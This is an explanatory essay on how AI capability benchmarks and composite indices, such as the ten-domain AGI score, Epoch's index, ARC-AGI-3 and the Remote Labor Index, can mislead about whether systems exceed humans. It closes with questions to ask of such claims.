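The test in *A Definition of AGI* gives no extra points for superhuman ability. A system that proved new theorems would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that had mastered school algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The score is useful for finding gaps, but it can't show how far a system exceeds people. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57% is out of date as a description of the best systems.

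The score depends on which abilities it leaves out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that gives sensory and motor skill half the total weight. A language model with no such skill but perfect marks in every other domain would score 50%.

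*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the ten-domain score for drawing on a century of work on human tests and for specifying whom it compares a system with. But the paper points out that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. An assistant that can plan a project when asked may be much less useful than one that notices a project needs planning.

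### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domains, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its *arithmetic mean*, the ordinary average, is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90.

The *geometric mean* multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the arithmetic mean makes lopsided systems look too general. He recalculated the ten-domain scores using a range of averages, some of which penalise weak domains heavily. The combined scores were 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

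Fourati is right that a missing ability can hold back the others, as poor memory would in almost any job. But the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to changes in scores near zero. If the tenth score in the example rose from 0 to 1, the geometric mean would go from 0 to 63, even though people might not notice any difference in practice. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16.

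He also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, which is closer to its score of 24 than to its ordinary average. That is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. The best average depends on the system's purpose. A score of 90 may be fair for a chemist's assistant that can't judge music, but probably not for one that can't remember yesterday's experiment.

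### Epoch's index and unequal units

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's benchmark results differently. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model at the benchmark's level scores 50%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the results together, then rescales *C* so that GPT-5 scores 150.

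Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own domain. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so a chess program presumably wouldn't appear. A low or missing score is therefore no evidence against superhuman ability in one domain. Small differences between scores may also mean nothing. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9), and these ranges overlap.

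Epoch says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of heating. If one student gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better.

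Lewis separates two problems. The score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to match what we care about. A rough match at both stages is often enough to show which of two systems is better, but showing *how much* better requires a very close match at both. Running speed, for example, has a good scale, and faster footballers tend to be better, but doubling a player's speed would not double his ability at football.

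Epoch's units depend on the curve it chose. On the usual curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that changing the curve would not change the broad picture much. He is more worried that people keep designing new benchmarks to distinguish the latest models. A change in the benchmarks could then look like a change in how fast AI is improving.

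This is a convincing objection to claims about size. For example, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI" because of its score in the ten domains. That estimate is useful only if the remaining points are about as hard to gain as the earlier ones, and a single missing ability could take a month or twenty years to add.

To show that a system is generally superior, a researcher needs to show only that it did better than people in each domain, by any margin. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is harder to establish because it requires a system to *greatly* exceed people, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the gap.

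### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its results show how misleading it can be to compare percentages from different tests.

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Astra was tested on that version. Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no other AI system had solved.

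This is strong evidence that Astra can solve very hard mathematical problems. Few mathematicians, if any, could solve nearly the whole set, because it covers specialised topics from different fields. So it is reasonable to call Astra superhuman at this kind of problem, but calling it superhuman at mathematics would require evidence about the rest of the subject, such as deciding which questions are worth asking and inventing concepts that other mathematicians find useful.

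ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that the player has to work out while playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the skills involved as dealing with novelty and ambiguity, planning and adapting. People can solve all of the games, so even a score of 99.9% shows only that Astra has roughly caught up with people at them, not that it is much better.

Astra's two scores on this test came from different *harnesses*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because the harness that produced it doesn't favour any company. The other harness used OpenAI's features for managing which information the model can use during a long task.

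Someone comparing Astra with a rival model should use 62.7%, while someone who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's software should use 99.9%. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness would be misleading.

OpenAI said Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning the test has little room left to show improvement. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Both statements can be true, because a system can reach the top of a test without having all the abilities people associate with general intelligence.

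Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, below the 65.0% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The exam contains graduate-level questions in subjects from physics to the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers rejected any question that leading AI models could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). One person would probably do very badly on the whole exam. So although this looks like Astra's weakest result, it may be further ahead of any individual here than on the games, where it scored 99.9%.

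Composite scores don't show whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better overall. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, an article from the software company MindStudio, reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Both scored 53 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 7 September 2026. A lead that disappears in another version of the index is poor evidence of a difference in general ability.

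The results show very broad knowledge and superhuman problem-solving in part of mathematics. They don't show that Astra is better than people in practically every domain that matters to them. The tests leave out most of those domains, including many that involve months of work or dealing with other people.

### Paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI systems can do projects that clients have paid for. Its 240 projects came from freelancers and include architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and audio editing. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with the original professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

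The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the best result so far, 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched less than a year earlier. Neither organisation has published a result for Astra.

The index is closer to ordinary work than a mathematics exam is, but it doesn't directly measure general superiority. It leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to clients, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. It compares a system's work with that of one competent professional, who needn't be among the best in the world. A second professional might not match the first on every project, so a system could reach human level before it scored 100%.

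The results also show that the work that is hard for AI systems differs from the work that is hard for people. A system's success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer. Current models could do in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at other work that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music. Reporting only how many hours of human work a model could complete would hide this unevenness.

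Human judges caught things that an automated judge missed. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the three-dimensional model that the picture should have come from was crude and unfinished. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the whole index, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the figure from human judges. This illustrates Lewis's point that a measure can rank things correctly while being badly wrong about the distances between them.

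Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and held them to the standards they expect of human work. Astra and Fable 5.1 scored highest, averaging 65% each. Hong and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks make models look more capable than this partly because their designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because developers train models for the tests. An average of 65% could mean that a system does about two-thirds of every task or that it finishes most tasks and fails the rest, and an employer would want to know which.

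### Questions to ask

A reader who meets a new claim can ask the following questions.

- **Better than whom?** The average adult, a working professional and the best person alive are very different standards. The people should also have had the same tools and a fair amount of time.
- **What took the test?** It might have been a model alone or a model with special software, and it might differ from the product on sale. OpenAI ran Astra's first tests on software attacks without the safeguards it uses in the released product.
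- **Could the system have practised on the questions?** A result on questions written after its training is more convincing, especially if someone other than the developer ran the test.
- **Who chose the test, and what other results are there?** If two models are equally good overall, each might lead on about ten of twenty benchmarks, and each company could advertise its own ten.
- **What does the domain include that the test leaves out?** A medical exam, for instance, may not test whether a doctor notices that a patient is hiding something.
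- **Has anybody looked for failures?** If so, it matters whether they searched for the worst cases or sampled ordinary ones, and whether the failures would affect other tasks.
- **What is behind the total?** A single score is much more useful with the full profile, the weights and the margin of error.
- **What should the system be able to do next if the claim is true?** Someone who calls a system superhuman at mathematics should be willing to name some mathematical work that nobody has tried it on, and predict how well it will do.
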